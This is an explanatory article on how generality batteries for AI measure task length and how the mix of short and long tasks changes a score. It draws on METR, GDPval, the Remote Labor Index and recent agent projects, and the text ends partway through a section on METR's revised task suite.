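# Multi-day and open-ended projects in tests of AI generality

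## What a generality battery is and how long its tasks take

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers give a system many different tasks, combine the results into a score, and argue from that score to a claim about how general the system is. A set of tasks used this way is a generality battery.

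The familiar batteries for language models resemble exams. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists the usual tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). Researchers treat performance across such a set as evidence for or against general intelligence.

Judging generality from a battery means generalizing from a sample, which works if the tasks in the battery resemble the tasks outside it in whatever makes tasks hard. A different sample can change the verdict on the same system. For example, a model that passes every exam but loses track of a bookkeeping job in its second week would count as general on a battery of exam questions but not on a battery of jobs. The AI researcher François Chollet raised the related objection in 2019 that developers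 can raise a system's skill at a benchmark with enough training data, so a high score need not reflect any general capacity to reason.

Most batteries consist of tasks that take a person minutes or hours, but much valuable work takes days or months and often has no answer key.

### Two ways of choosing the tasks

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates systems on performance and generality. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The three higher tiers require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th, and outperforming everyone. Generality has only two values, narrow and general, and a general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so ChatGPT was rated "Emerging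 AGI" in September 2023 even though it already wrote short essays at the "Competent" level.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-valued scale. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. But adding levels does not settle which tasks to count, and Morris and colleagues deliberately leave that open. They ask which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must pass and whether some are compulsory, but they propose no benchmark.

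"Levels of AGI" proposes that a good generality battery include tests of language, reasoning and the ability to learn new skills, as well as open-ended or interactive tasks, some of which people might have to judge qualitatively. It suggests that such tasks, though hard to turn into a benchmark, probably resemble the things people value more closely than traditional AI metrics do. One of the earlier proposals it reviews is a test by Mustafa Suleyman in which an AI gets $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1,000,000. The paper criticizes the test's narrow focus on profit but supports its use of complex, multi-step work. Long projects have therefore had a place in thinking about generality since at least 2023, though the framework doesn't specify how large that place should be.

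Under their rule, testers can show that a system is not general at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To show that it is general, they keep adding tasks to what Morris and colleagues call a "living benchmark", until any failures they haven't tested for would be too specialised or atypical to matter in practice. A battery without long projects cannot meet that condition, because a failure on month-long work would be neither specialised nor atypical.

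Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do specify the tasks. For them an AI counts as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. The ten abilities count for 10% each:

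- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% on this scale, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

The battery contains no projects, as its sample items show. One writing item is a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise. Planning is worth one point in a hundred, and its sample item is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights. The memory items do span days, but they consist of two short exchanges with no work in between. In one, the system has to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before.

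A generality battery tests abilities separately because failure at a whole project does not reveal which ability was missing, and a system that succeeds may have used a strength in one area to cover a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues want to expose weaknesses hidden in this way. They also say that their score is not a direct predictor of automation, and they warn that a single total can hide a crippling gap. A system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage, for example, would in effect have amnesia. Their one direct remark about long work is that developers make up for missing memory by feeding the model very long texts, which, they write, fails to scale for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. This is a prediction from a low score on one ability, and the battery has no item that would check it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026)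 points out that definitions of this type also leave unstated whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it step by step.

Google DeepMind's follow-up to the 2023 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), takes the same approach. It divides cognition into ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and proposes to test each with tasks that developers have not seen. Burnell and colleagues also state that such tests do not replace end-to-end evaluation on the work a system will actually do. So neither group presents a battery of short tests as a measure of project work, and readers who treat the score as one are making their own inference.

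### Agents, baselines and working time

A project requires an agent, a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, so that it can act over many steps rather than answer one question and stop. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls this software the harness. It runs the loop, stores notes, and retries after errors. The survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so an agent's score reflects both the model and the harness. Burnell and colleagues accept this and recommend testing the system as a whole, though they admit the approach is awkward because it resembles saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

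To say how long a task is, testers need a person. A human baseline is a timed attempt at a task by a skilled person, and the time that person needs is the task's human working time. (Burnell and colleagues use "human baseline" differently. They mean the scores of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which yields a percentile and not a duration.)

The most systematic timing comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which very slow attempts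 raise less than they would an ordinary average. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give a length of two hours rather than two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

A task's length is the time a person needs to complete it, not the time the AI takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person being timed is also new to the problem. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and thinks its times probably overstate how long a professional needs in a familiar job. An employee who knows the code might finish the same task much sooner.

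### Human working times in well-known benchmarks

Few benchmarks report how long their tasks take people. Chen and colleagues checked the papers behind about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks and found a clean human time for each level of difficulty in only one, GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. They found no human times in the papers behind SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, three of the most widely used. This may slightly understate the data available, because *Where is my ten minute AGI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a median of about 112 seconds for people on OSWorld. The shortage still limits what researchers can study. To compare domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR had to pick nine existing benchmarks for which someone could at least estimate the human times.

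Two collections are closer to paid work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to more than 12,000 examples of text-based job tasks and to report how long each task would take a person. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought finished projects from freelancers and collected the number of hours each project had taken. The table gives the available figures for these and five other task sets.

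| Task set | Typical task | Human working time per task | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a desktop computer | About 2 minutes (median) | Epoch AI |
| WebArena | Jobs on realistic websites | None in its own paper | Chen and colleagues |
| SWE-bench | Fixing a reported problem in real software | None in its own paper | Chen and colleagues |
| METR's suite | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Seconds to several hours | Mostly timed attempts; range as Mertens and colleagues give it |
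| SWE-Bench Pro | Larger changes to business software | "Hours to days" | The benchmark's own description, in Chen and colleagues |
| Job-task survey | Text-based tasks from across US occupations | Mostly 1 to 10 hours | Workers' reports, in Mertens and colleagues |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 11.5 hours (median), 28.9 (mean) | Freelancers' reports, in Mazeika and colleagues |

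Exam-style sets such as MMLU would mostly belong near the top. They consist of single questions that someone who knows the subject can usually answer in minutes, though this is a guess based on the type of question, not on measured times.

The median project in the Remote Labor Index is roughly 370 times as long as the median OSWorld task. The exact ratio is unreliable because task times were variously measured by stopwatch, estimated by workers or recalled by freelancers, but no plausible error would close a gap of that size. Even at the bottom of the table, though, the typical item takes only a day or two of work.

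### How long real projects take

Freelance work is the easiest to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found that completion times in their collection match those of a random sample of jobs on Upwork, a large freelance platform. The median job takes about one and a half eight-hour days, and the mean is about three and a half. Clients had already cut these jobs down to a size one outsider could deliver, and the collection leaves out projects that require interaction with other people, so it provides little evidence about what employees do over a quarter.

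The survey by Mertens and colleagues covers far more occupations. Its tasks averaged 21.3 hours in architecture and engineering, 20.2 in computing and mathematics, 10.1 in law and 3.2 in office support. A minority of long tasks raises these averages, and 98% of all tasks took between about six minutes and five days. The upper end is partly a result of the survey's design, because every task had to fit into one self-contained prompt. That rules out most work that depends on opening files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues, including any project that needs three months of such exchanges.

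Some of the better records of projects that run that long come from research, particularly from systematic reviews, in which a team gathers and assesses all the studies on a question under a written protocol. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* found that reviews of animal studies took a median of 11.5 months from start to journal submission, with a range from a few days to almost four years. The researchers had planned on 6.8 months.

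These are calendar months, and the people involved were presumably doing other things as well. Working hours are much harder to find, but *Modular literature review* gives them for one health-policy review, which took 12 months from start to results and 9,360 hours of work by the team. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced task horizon (the human working time at which a model has a stated chance of success, usually 50%), counts a working month as 167 hours, which makes the review 56 months of labour done in one year. The review was unusually large. Its information specialists alone spent 420 hours on it, whereas medical librarians in a survey, *It takes longer than you think*, reported an average of 26.9 hours and a median of 18.5 for their standard tasks on a review. The same kind of project can therefore be recorded as a year, thousands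 of hours or half a week, depending on whether the figure is calendar time, the whole team's hours or one specialist's hours.

Beyond cases like these, there is little data on how long tasks take. The main catalogue of American work is O\*NET, a Labor Department database that divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. It records how often workers do each task but not how long one instance takes, and Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, found no public dataset that does. They instead asked language models which of two tasks takes longer, then solved for durations that add up to a normal working day. Even perfect durations for these tasks would not show how long projects take, because a single task such as "Write fiction or nonfiction prose" covers both a chapter and a novel.

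Nobody can therefore say what share of work comes in projects lasting a week, a month or a year, or what share of a battery should. But such work exists, people pay a good deal for it, and the batteries behind most claims of generality contain almost none of it. A system can score high on them without ever having worked on one project for a full working week. This leaves open what a high score on short tasks shows about work that lasts days or months.

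## What makes a project long

The length of the health-policy review can be measured in calendar time (a year) or in labour (9,360 hours). If an AI agent did the same review, its length could also be measured by how long the agent ran or how much of its own earlier work it had to keep track of. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking the Residual*, a position paper from the technology company Tencent, that these quantities tend to rise together in tasks that researchers collect from real work, but don't have to. If a benchmark's designers treat them all as "length", nobody can tell what a low score on the long tasks measured.

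The table defines five of them. The last column gives a change that affects one but not another. A stage here is a part of a project whose completion someone can check separately.

| Quantity | Definition | A change that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | The time a skilled person needs to complete the task | Replace a newcomer with someone who knows the code: fewer hours, same stages |
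| Number of stages | How many separately checkable parts the project requires | Add ten unrelated repairs: more stages, no longer chain |
| Dependency depth | The number of stages on the longest chain in which each stage builds on the one before | Make each repair rely on the last: a longer chain, same number of stages |
| Running time | The time from the agent's start to its finish | Use faster hardware: less running time, same task |
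| History | The earlier messages, results and decisions the model must carry in order to act correctly | Restart the agent from a good one-page summary: less history, same stages |

### Stages and chains

Peng and colleagues contrast two programming jobs. The first, a hundred independent file renames, has a hundred stages but a dependency depth of one, because a mistake in one rename doesn't affect the others. The second starts with a change to an application's data model (say, a new field in each customer record), then continues through the storage code, the interface that other programs use to request the data, and the client, which is the part the customer sees. It has four stages and a depth of four. If the agent defines the field wrongly, it will build the storage code on that error and may not find out until the client shows the wrong thing. The first job is 25 times as long as the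 second when measured by number of stages, but a quarter as long when measured by depth.

The number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure of a project's length, because one command can change hundreds of files, while finding a single bug can take dozens of actions and complete only one stage.

Depth also has a weakness, because it depends on how someone divides the project into stages. Merging the storage and interface work into one stage, for example, reduces the migration's depth from four to three. Peng and colleagues accept this and ask designers to publish the division they used and to check whether their conclusions hold under another reasonable one. Comparing depths therefore makes sense within a battery whose tasks the same people divided by the same rules, but probably means little across batteries.

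### Work that splits

METR similarly counts work as one task only if it is a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By that rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. METR treats searching for a few facts in a ten-million-word text the same way, since many people could each read a part of it. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

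A long project, in the sense that matters for generality, is a single piece of work that would take a skilled person more than a working day and cannot be split into independent parts. Without the second condition, anyone could make a "month-long" test by combining short questions.

METR's rule gives a yes-or-no answer, but many real projects can be only partly split up. A study with forty one-hour interviews followed by ten hours of writing contains 50 hours of work, but forty interviewers and one writer could finish it in 11. The rule doesn't settle which of those figures is the project's length. Systematic reviews pose the same problem, because any number of readers can share the screening of abstracts, but nobody can write the synthesis until the findings are in. One solution is to give both the total hours and the hours along the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. These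 are 1,000 and 1 for the thousand maths problems, while both are 8 for the four-stage migration, at two hours a stage.

Tasks that are independent in principle can start to affect one another when a single agent does all of them. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that no solution could skip or by combining several unrelated tasks into one. The combined tasks required at least as many actions as their parts added together, and often more, because the agent also had to check that one job had not spoiled another. A robot stacking cubes, for example, might have to confirm that it hadn't knocked over a cylinder it had placed earlier. Similarly, an agent that does a hundred renames in one conversation has the record of the first fifty-nine in its context when it reaches the sixtieth.

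### Running time and history

When people say that an agent "worked for eight hours", they usually mean running time. METR doesn't publish agents' exact times because they vary so much with which company serves the model and how testers set up the agent.

Running time also makes a task look longer when an agent fails. If an agent takes fifty actions on a simple job because it keeps failing at the same step, Wang and colleagues say it is repeatedly failing a short task. They prefer to count the fewest effective actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight by their count, however many attempts a particular agent makes. This excludes wasted actions, but it doesn't give a common scale for different kinds of work. Agents that control robots can fail after only a few actions in a row, while agents on websites can remain reliable over a similar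 number.

History is harder to define, but two tasks in *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) isolate it well. Agents in this benchmark mostly watch web pages and wait for something to happen. In one task, the agent must alert the user when a post passes 100 likes. In the other, it must do so when the post gets 100 more likes. The wait and the final action can be identical. But an agent with no memory can do the first task by looking at the page once, while for the second it has to know how many likes the post had at the start.

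The accuracy of a model's earlier work matters as well as the amount. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who tested models at the same point in a task, with earlier records in the same format, and varied only how many of the earlier answers were wrong. Models did better afterwards when fewer of those answers were wrong. A long history of correct work may therefore be easier to continue from than a short one full of mistakes, in which case ranking the two by word count would get the order wrong.

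### An agent's hours and a person's weeks

Human working time seems the most reliable of the five measures, because it doesn't depend on the agent or on how anyone divides the project into stages. It becomes less reliable when agents take on work that nobody has timed.

In August 2026, a team of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude models translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A community of mathematicians had been working on the same task since 2024, and people expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* also describes a step labeled "weeks" that one agent took over on the tenth day and finished in two hours and sixteen minutes.

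A step that would take a person three weeks is still three weeks long, however quickly an agent finishes it. But nobody measured how long this step would take a person. The "weeks" label came from the agents' own planning and may not refer to human time. On the fifth morning, their shared plan gave "1–3 weeks" for the rest of another major part, which they finished that evening. That estimate seems more like a bad forecast of their own progress. If the label did mean human time, two 40-hour weeks would make the agent about 35 times as fast as a person on that step, whereas METR finds that agents are typically several times faster.

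Claude's explanation was that a proof it had written on the Friday already contained the hard part "in disguise". A mathematician who had that proof might also have needed far less than weeks. Human working time is always measured from some starting point, and METR measures it for a skilled person who is new to the problem. A step deep inside a project starts from everything the project has produced so far, so a quoted human time means little unless someone states what earlier work the person would have had.

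The Fermat run also shows that agents can work in parallel on a project with deep dependencies. The finished proof rests on about 29,500 intermediate theorems, many of which depend on one another, yet dozens of agents could work at once because they wrote down the exact statement of each theorem before anyone had proved it. One agent could then assume a theorem and build on it while another was still trying to prove it. By the ninth day, all sixteen steps of one part were ready and depended only on a single foundational result that was still unproved. When the agents proved the last open statement on the eleventh day, the rest of the proof was complete within seconds.

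So steps that depend on each other logically don't always have to be done one after another. Similarly, a software team can agree on an interface in advance so that the people writing the client don't have to wait for the people writing the storage code. This only works if the advance description is correct, and the agents caught several false statements as they worked. A tester can use dependency depth to judge how far an early error can spread, but not how long the work must take.

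In early attempts, the agents failed: they lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which, and Anthropic credits the map with easing their memory problems. How much history an agent must keep track of therefore depends partly on the harness, and can vary greatly even for the same project.

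### A theorem nobody had proved

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem. A bounded linear operator is a transformation that respects addition and scaling and never stretches anything by more than a fixed factor. The problem asks whether every such operator on the Hilbert space ℓ², an infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space with its lengths and angles, maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. An internal Claude model built an operator with no such subspace. The written proof is five pages long. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the computer-checked version runs to 3,753 lines and passed three independent proof checkers.

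The task was to find the proof, so its human working time can't be measured by how long a specialist needs to follow the proof and write it out. That takes little time, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a full walkthrough by 6 December.

One could instead add up the time people have spent on the problem. The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, traces partial results back to 1954. Nobody logged the hours, and some went into trying to prove that no counterexample exists. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every such operator has an invariant subspace, but they withdrew it when a gap was found within days. Per Enflo claimed the same result in 2023. It is hard to say how much of that effort should count as time spent on a counterexample.

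The remaining candidate is the time a good mathematician would have needed if no AI had found the proof first. Jacob Hilton, for example, describes in a LessWrong post a possible future AI that returns a proof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found one in, say, ten years. This conveys scale but doesn't work as a measurement, partly because nobody can run the comparison and partly because the answer depends on when the mathematician starts. On 5 November Claude, already working on the problem, read a construction that OpenAI had published in October for a weaker result. It had the proof on 14 November. A mathematician who started in September, without that construction, would have faced a different and presumably longer task.

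METR's method relies on successful human attempts, so it gives no number here. Failed attempts could supply a lower bound. If ten specialists had each spent 1,000 recorded hours from the same starting point and failed, "more than 1,000 hours" would be a fair entry. No such records seem to exist for this problem, so the accurate entry is a blank marked "no human has done this", next to the agent's starting point and how much effort it used. The same applies to the Jacobian conjecture, another decades-old problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to it with Claude Fable 5 in July.

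The amount of work an agent does can't define a project's length. An unreleased Claude model found a new lower bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function over two sessions, which Anthropic says used 31 million output tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model writes). The translation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which checked a result known since 1995, took about six billion, nearly 200 times as many.

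These cases support critics' objection to measuring difficulty by human time. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's feat was three-fifths as hard. A reader commented on the essay that you can't know how hard a problem is until you have solved it, and that even then you may have missed an easier way. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applies the point to a hypothetical test task of several months, which might consist of many straightforward parts, like a typical large software job, or of one tricky theorem.

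The objection seems right about difficulty. Human working time combines the hours spent finding out which steps to take with the hours spent carrying them out, and the two can call for different abilities. Nearly all the labour in the Fermat translation went into carrying out known steps, while the whole difficulty of the invariant subspace problem was finding them. Human time can still be useful for ordinary projects, where someone has done similar work before and an employer wants to know how much of it a system can take over.

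### Waiting time

A scientist who spends an hour setting up an experiment, waits three weeks and spends an hour reading the result has done two hours of work in three weeks. If each result determines the next experiment, ten rounds take thirty weeks but only twenty hours of work. Waiting for client replies, approvals and deliveries also lengthens a project without adding work.

SentinelBench lets testers lengthen the wait in a task without giving the agent more to accomplish. Its 100 tasks normally fit into ten minutes, but a setting spreads the same scripted events over a longer period. One task is to watch a jobs page and apply if a new post mentions a particular piece of software. In twenty of the tasks, the event the agent is watching for never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out.

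Waiting adds no work to a task, but a badly designed agent can do a lot of extra work while it waits. Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to 40 minutes and ran GPT-5.4 with two tools. With a tool that paused for a set time, after which the agent had to check the page again, it completed 56% of the tasks for $4.65. With a tool that watched the page and resumed when the content changed, it completed 69% for $0.48. A test with long waits therefore measures whether an agent can stay on a job cheaply without losing track of it. That skill is useful, but waiting through a 40-minute task shouldn't count as 40 minutes of work.

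Waiting also limits what a fast agent can gain. Suppose a project needs 40 hours of work and 200 hours of waiting, with no overlap. An agent that works five times as fast as a person cuts the total from 240 hours to 208, or 13%. In practice, the thousand or so runs in one of METR's own evaluations should in theory take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Some of the extra time is spent fixing broken software and reviewing suspicious runs rather than waiting, but a faster model under test would remove very little of it.

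### Which length to report

To explain why agents fail on long projects, researchers need to know the number of stages and the dependency depth, and they need a published account of how each project was divided into stages. Peng and colleagues propose building tasks from shallow or deep chains of easier or harder stages, which gives four combinations. The shallow chains of easier stages are independent repairs with clear tests, while the deep chains of harder stages involve a migration across several modules with little feedback and no easy way to recover from a mistake. If an agent does worse on deep chains despite equal success on the separate stages, the difficulty of the stages can't be the reason. The next step is to vary the history, for instance by running the same simple operations with the full record, with a compressed record and with a fresh start. The horizon residual, which compares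 success on a whole project with a prediction from its stages, relies on the same information about stages and dependencies.

Cost and running time, divided into working and waiting, are the useful figures for planning a budget or schedule. They describe one agent in one harness and will go out of date with the next model, so they are poor labels for the task itself.

A claim about generality, or about which jobs a system could take over, needs to measure project length in human working time. Of the five measures, this is the most practical for comparing a legal brief with a database repair, and it is the one employers already pay for. The figure should exclude waiting and be reported with what the person had to start from and whether the time was measured or guessed. It should be left blank for unsolved problems. If a test battery reported only total hours, its longest tasks could all be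 work that splits into independent parts, so each task's dependency depth should also be reported to distinguish, for example, a thousand maths problems from six months of debugging.

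## How the mix of task lengths changes a generality score

A battery's score is usually an average: the share of tasks the system completed. If most of the tasks are short, the score mostly reflects how well the system does on short tasks. The inflation argument holds that this makes the score too high:

1. A battery's score is an average over mostly short tasks.
2. Systems succeed less often as tasks get longer.
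3. The work that people take the score to represent contains more long projects than the battery does.
4. So the score is higher than the system's success rate on that work.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because shifting weight from tasks with a high success rate to tasks with a lower one always lowers the average. But the size of the drop depends on how much weight shifts and how far apart the success rates are, and two of the premises are less certain than they seem.

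### A worked example

Suppose a test battery has 100 tasks, and we know how the hours in the target work (the work the score is supposed to represent) are split between short and long tasks.

| Human working time | Tasks in the battery | Success rate | Share of hours in the target work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 70 | 95% | 20% |
| 1 to 8 hours | 25 | 75% | 30% |
| Several days | 5 | 30% | 50% |

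If every task counts equally, the score is 0.70 × 95 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.05 × 30 = 86.75, or about 87%. If the tasks are weighted by their shares of the target work, the score is 0.20 × 95 + 0.30 × 75 + 0.50 × 30 = 56.5%. The system's performance is the same in both calculations, so the 30-point gap comes entirely from the weights.

Equal weighting also hides progress on long projects. If the next model doubles the success rate on multi-day tasks from 30% to 60%, the equally weighted score of 87% rises by only 1.5 points, while the score of 56.5% rises by 15 points.

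Real batteries are about as lopsided as this one. METR built its first suite to cover a wide range of task lengths, but even there, 66 of the 170 tasks were 30 seconds or shorter, and only 14 were eight hours or longer.

### Counting jobs or counting hours

Most of the gap in the example comes from comparing a count of tasks with a share of hours. Suppose the average task takes half an hour in the shortest band, three hours in the middle one and 24 hours in the longest. The battery then contains 35, 75 and 120 hours of work in the three bands, so multi-day tasks make up 52% of its hours. Weighting the battery's score by these hours gives about 55%, close to the figure for the target work.

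The target work's hours can also be converted into numbers of jobs. If 20%, 30% and 50% of its hours are in the three bands, about 77% of its jobs take under an hour and only 4% take several days. The system would complete 89% of all jobs in the target work. Counted by jobs, the battery has a slightly larger share of long projects than the target work, so the 87% score isn't inflated.

So the third premise can be true when work is measured in hours and false when it is measured in jobs, even for the same test battery and the same work. A manager who wants to know how many requests a system will finish should count jobs, but a claim that the system could do most of what people are paid for should be based on hours. The inflation argument works only against that kind of claim.

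The task lengths in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) show how much a count by tasks can differ from a count by hours. OpenAI collected the set's 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. A quarter of the tasks take two hours or less, half take four or less, and three quarters take eight or less, but the mean is 8.6 hours. Even if every task in the shorter three quarters took as long as those limits allow, those tasks would contribute only 3.5 hours to the mean. The longest quarter therefore accounts for at least 59% of the total hours. One 605-hour task makes up less than a thousandth of the set by count but about 5% of it by hours.

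Weighting by hours has its own bias when tasks are scored pass or fail, because a failed 24-hour project counts as 24 hours undone even if the agent finished most of it. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine GPT-5's work on tasks where graders had preferred the professional's version. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A client could have used much of that work, so an hour-weighted success rate may understate how much labour a system saves.

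### Whether longer tasks are harder

There is good evidence that AI success rates fall as software tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the average success rate across models fell steadily with the logarithm of human working time, which explained about 80% of the variation. In GDPval, which covers many occupations, models also did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their results declined steadily as tasks got longer. One likely reason is that a long task gives an agent more chances to make an error that affects later steps.

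A benchmark with shorter tasks can be harder for models than one with longer tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the collection of freelance projects, with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. Tasks took humans an average of about 2 hours in APEX-Agents, 7 in GDPval and 29 in the Remote Labor Index. The best scores in February 2026 were 30% on APEX-Agents, 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The designers of APEX-Agents had revised its tasks to make them harder for models and had put them in file systems full of irrelevant documents.

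A single model can also score similarly on short and long tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives a score of 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a cleaned-up version of the desktop benchmark whose tasks take people about two minutes. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, OpenAI's internal programming benchmark. AI News' *GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's most capable agentic AI model yet* reports that those tasks have a median estimated human time of 20 hours. The two scores differ by less than six points despite a roughly 600-fold difference in task length.

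The strongest evidence against the idea that AI success falls as projects get longer comes from the Remote Labor Index. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken a freelancer and found that success was flat or rose slightly with length. The models could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finished some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

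Errors in the freelancers' reported times could have obscured a real decline, though Brand and Burnham note that the times correlate well with what clients paid, so they can't be mostly noise. A decline is also hard to detect when the best system passes only 38 of 240 projects. But the more natural explanation is that the projects differ in kind as well as in length. One of the longest public examples, at 60 hours, is a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations. It seemed to Brand and Burnham that such projects take people a long time because they involve many fiddly details, which is different from having a long chain of dependent stages.

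Length therefore seems to predict failure among tasks of the same kind, but not much across different kinds. Even among software tasks, METR found that models did worse on "messier" ones (for example, where the environment changes during the task) than on cleaner ones of the same length. If a battery's short tasks are exam questions and its long ones are video projects, the difference in success between them may have little to do with length, in which case correcting the score for length would adjust for the wrong factor.

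### The missing distribution of real work

Readers could object that the example's figures of 20%, 30% and 50% are made up, since nobody knows how working hours divide between short and long tasks.

The objection is right about the 56.5%, but it weakens the claim that 87% is too high less. If the two shorter bands stay in the ratio of 20 to 30 and *L* is the share of hours in multi-day projects, the weighted score is 83 − 53*L* percent. That is about 70% if multi-day projects take up a quarter of working hours, and about 43% if they take up three quarters. Even with no multi-day projects, the score is only 83%, because the target work still has a larger share of medium-length tasks than the battery. People who accept the success rates can therefore disagree widely about how much of real work is multi-day projects and still agree that 87% overstates this system's success when tasks are weighted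 by hours.

A less familiar problem is whose hours to count. On a small set of repairs to its own software, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer half an hour would take a contractor between two and a half and nine hours, which moves it up one or two bands. Agents' success on these repairs was in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR times its tasks on newcomers, while surveys and payrolls record the hours of people who know their jobs. A project that takes an employee three days is therefore probably harder for an agent than a battery task labelled "three days", and combining payroll weights with the battery's success rates would still give too high a score.

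The mix of task lengths is also changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Most of the Remote Labor Index projects that have dates come from the five years before the index's release in 2025, so weights based on them reflect an earlier market.

Weights could instead come from records of what people ask AI to do. Anthropic (2026) has published measures of how complex the tasks in real conversations with Claude are, how much autonomy people give it and how often it succeeds. These describe actual demand, but people presumably avoid giving a model projects they expect it to fail at. A battery weighted this way would therefore contain few long projects until models got better at them.

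### What happened when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite, so readers can compare each model's published task horizon at 50% success before and after the mix of tasks changed. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number estimated to take eight hours or more grew from 14 to 31.

| Result | First suite | Second suite |
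|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of task horizon since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (reusing the oldest models' estimates) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-5's task horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5's task horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Task horizons of two GPT-4 versions | 5.4 and 8.5 minutes | 3.5 and 3.6 minutes |

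Shortening the post-2024 doubling time from 109 days to 89 raises the growth in task horizon over a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold.

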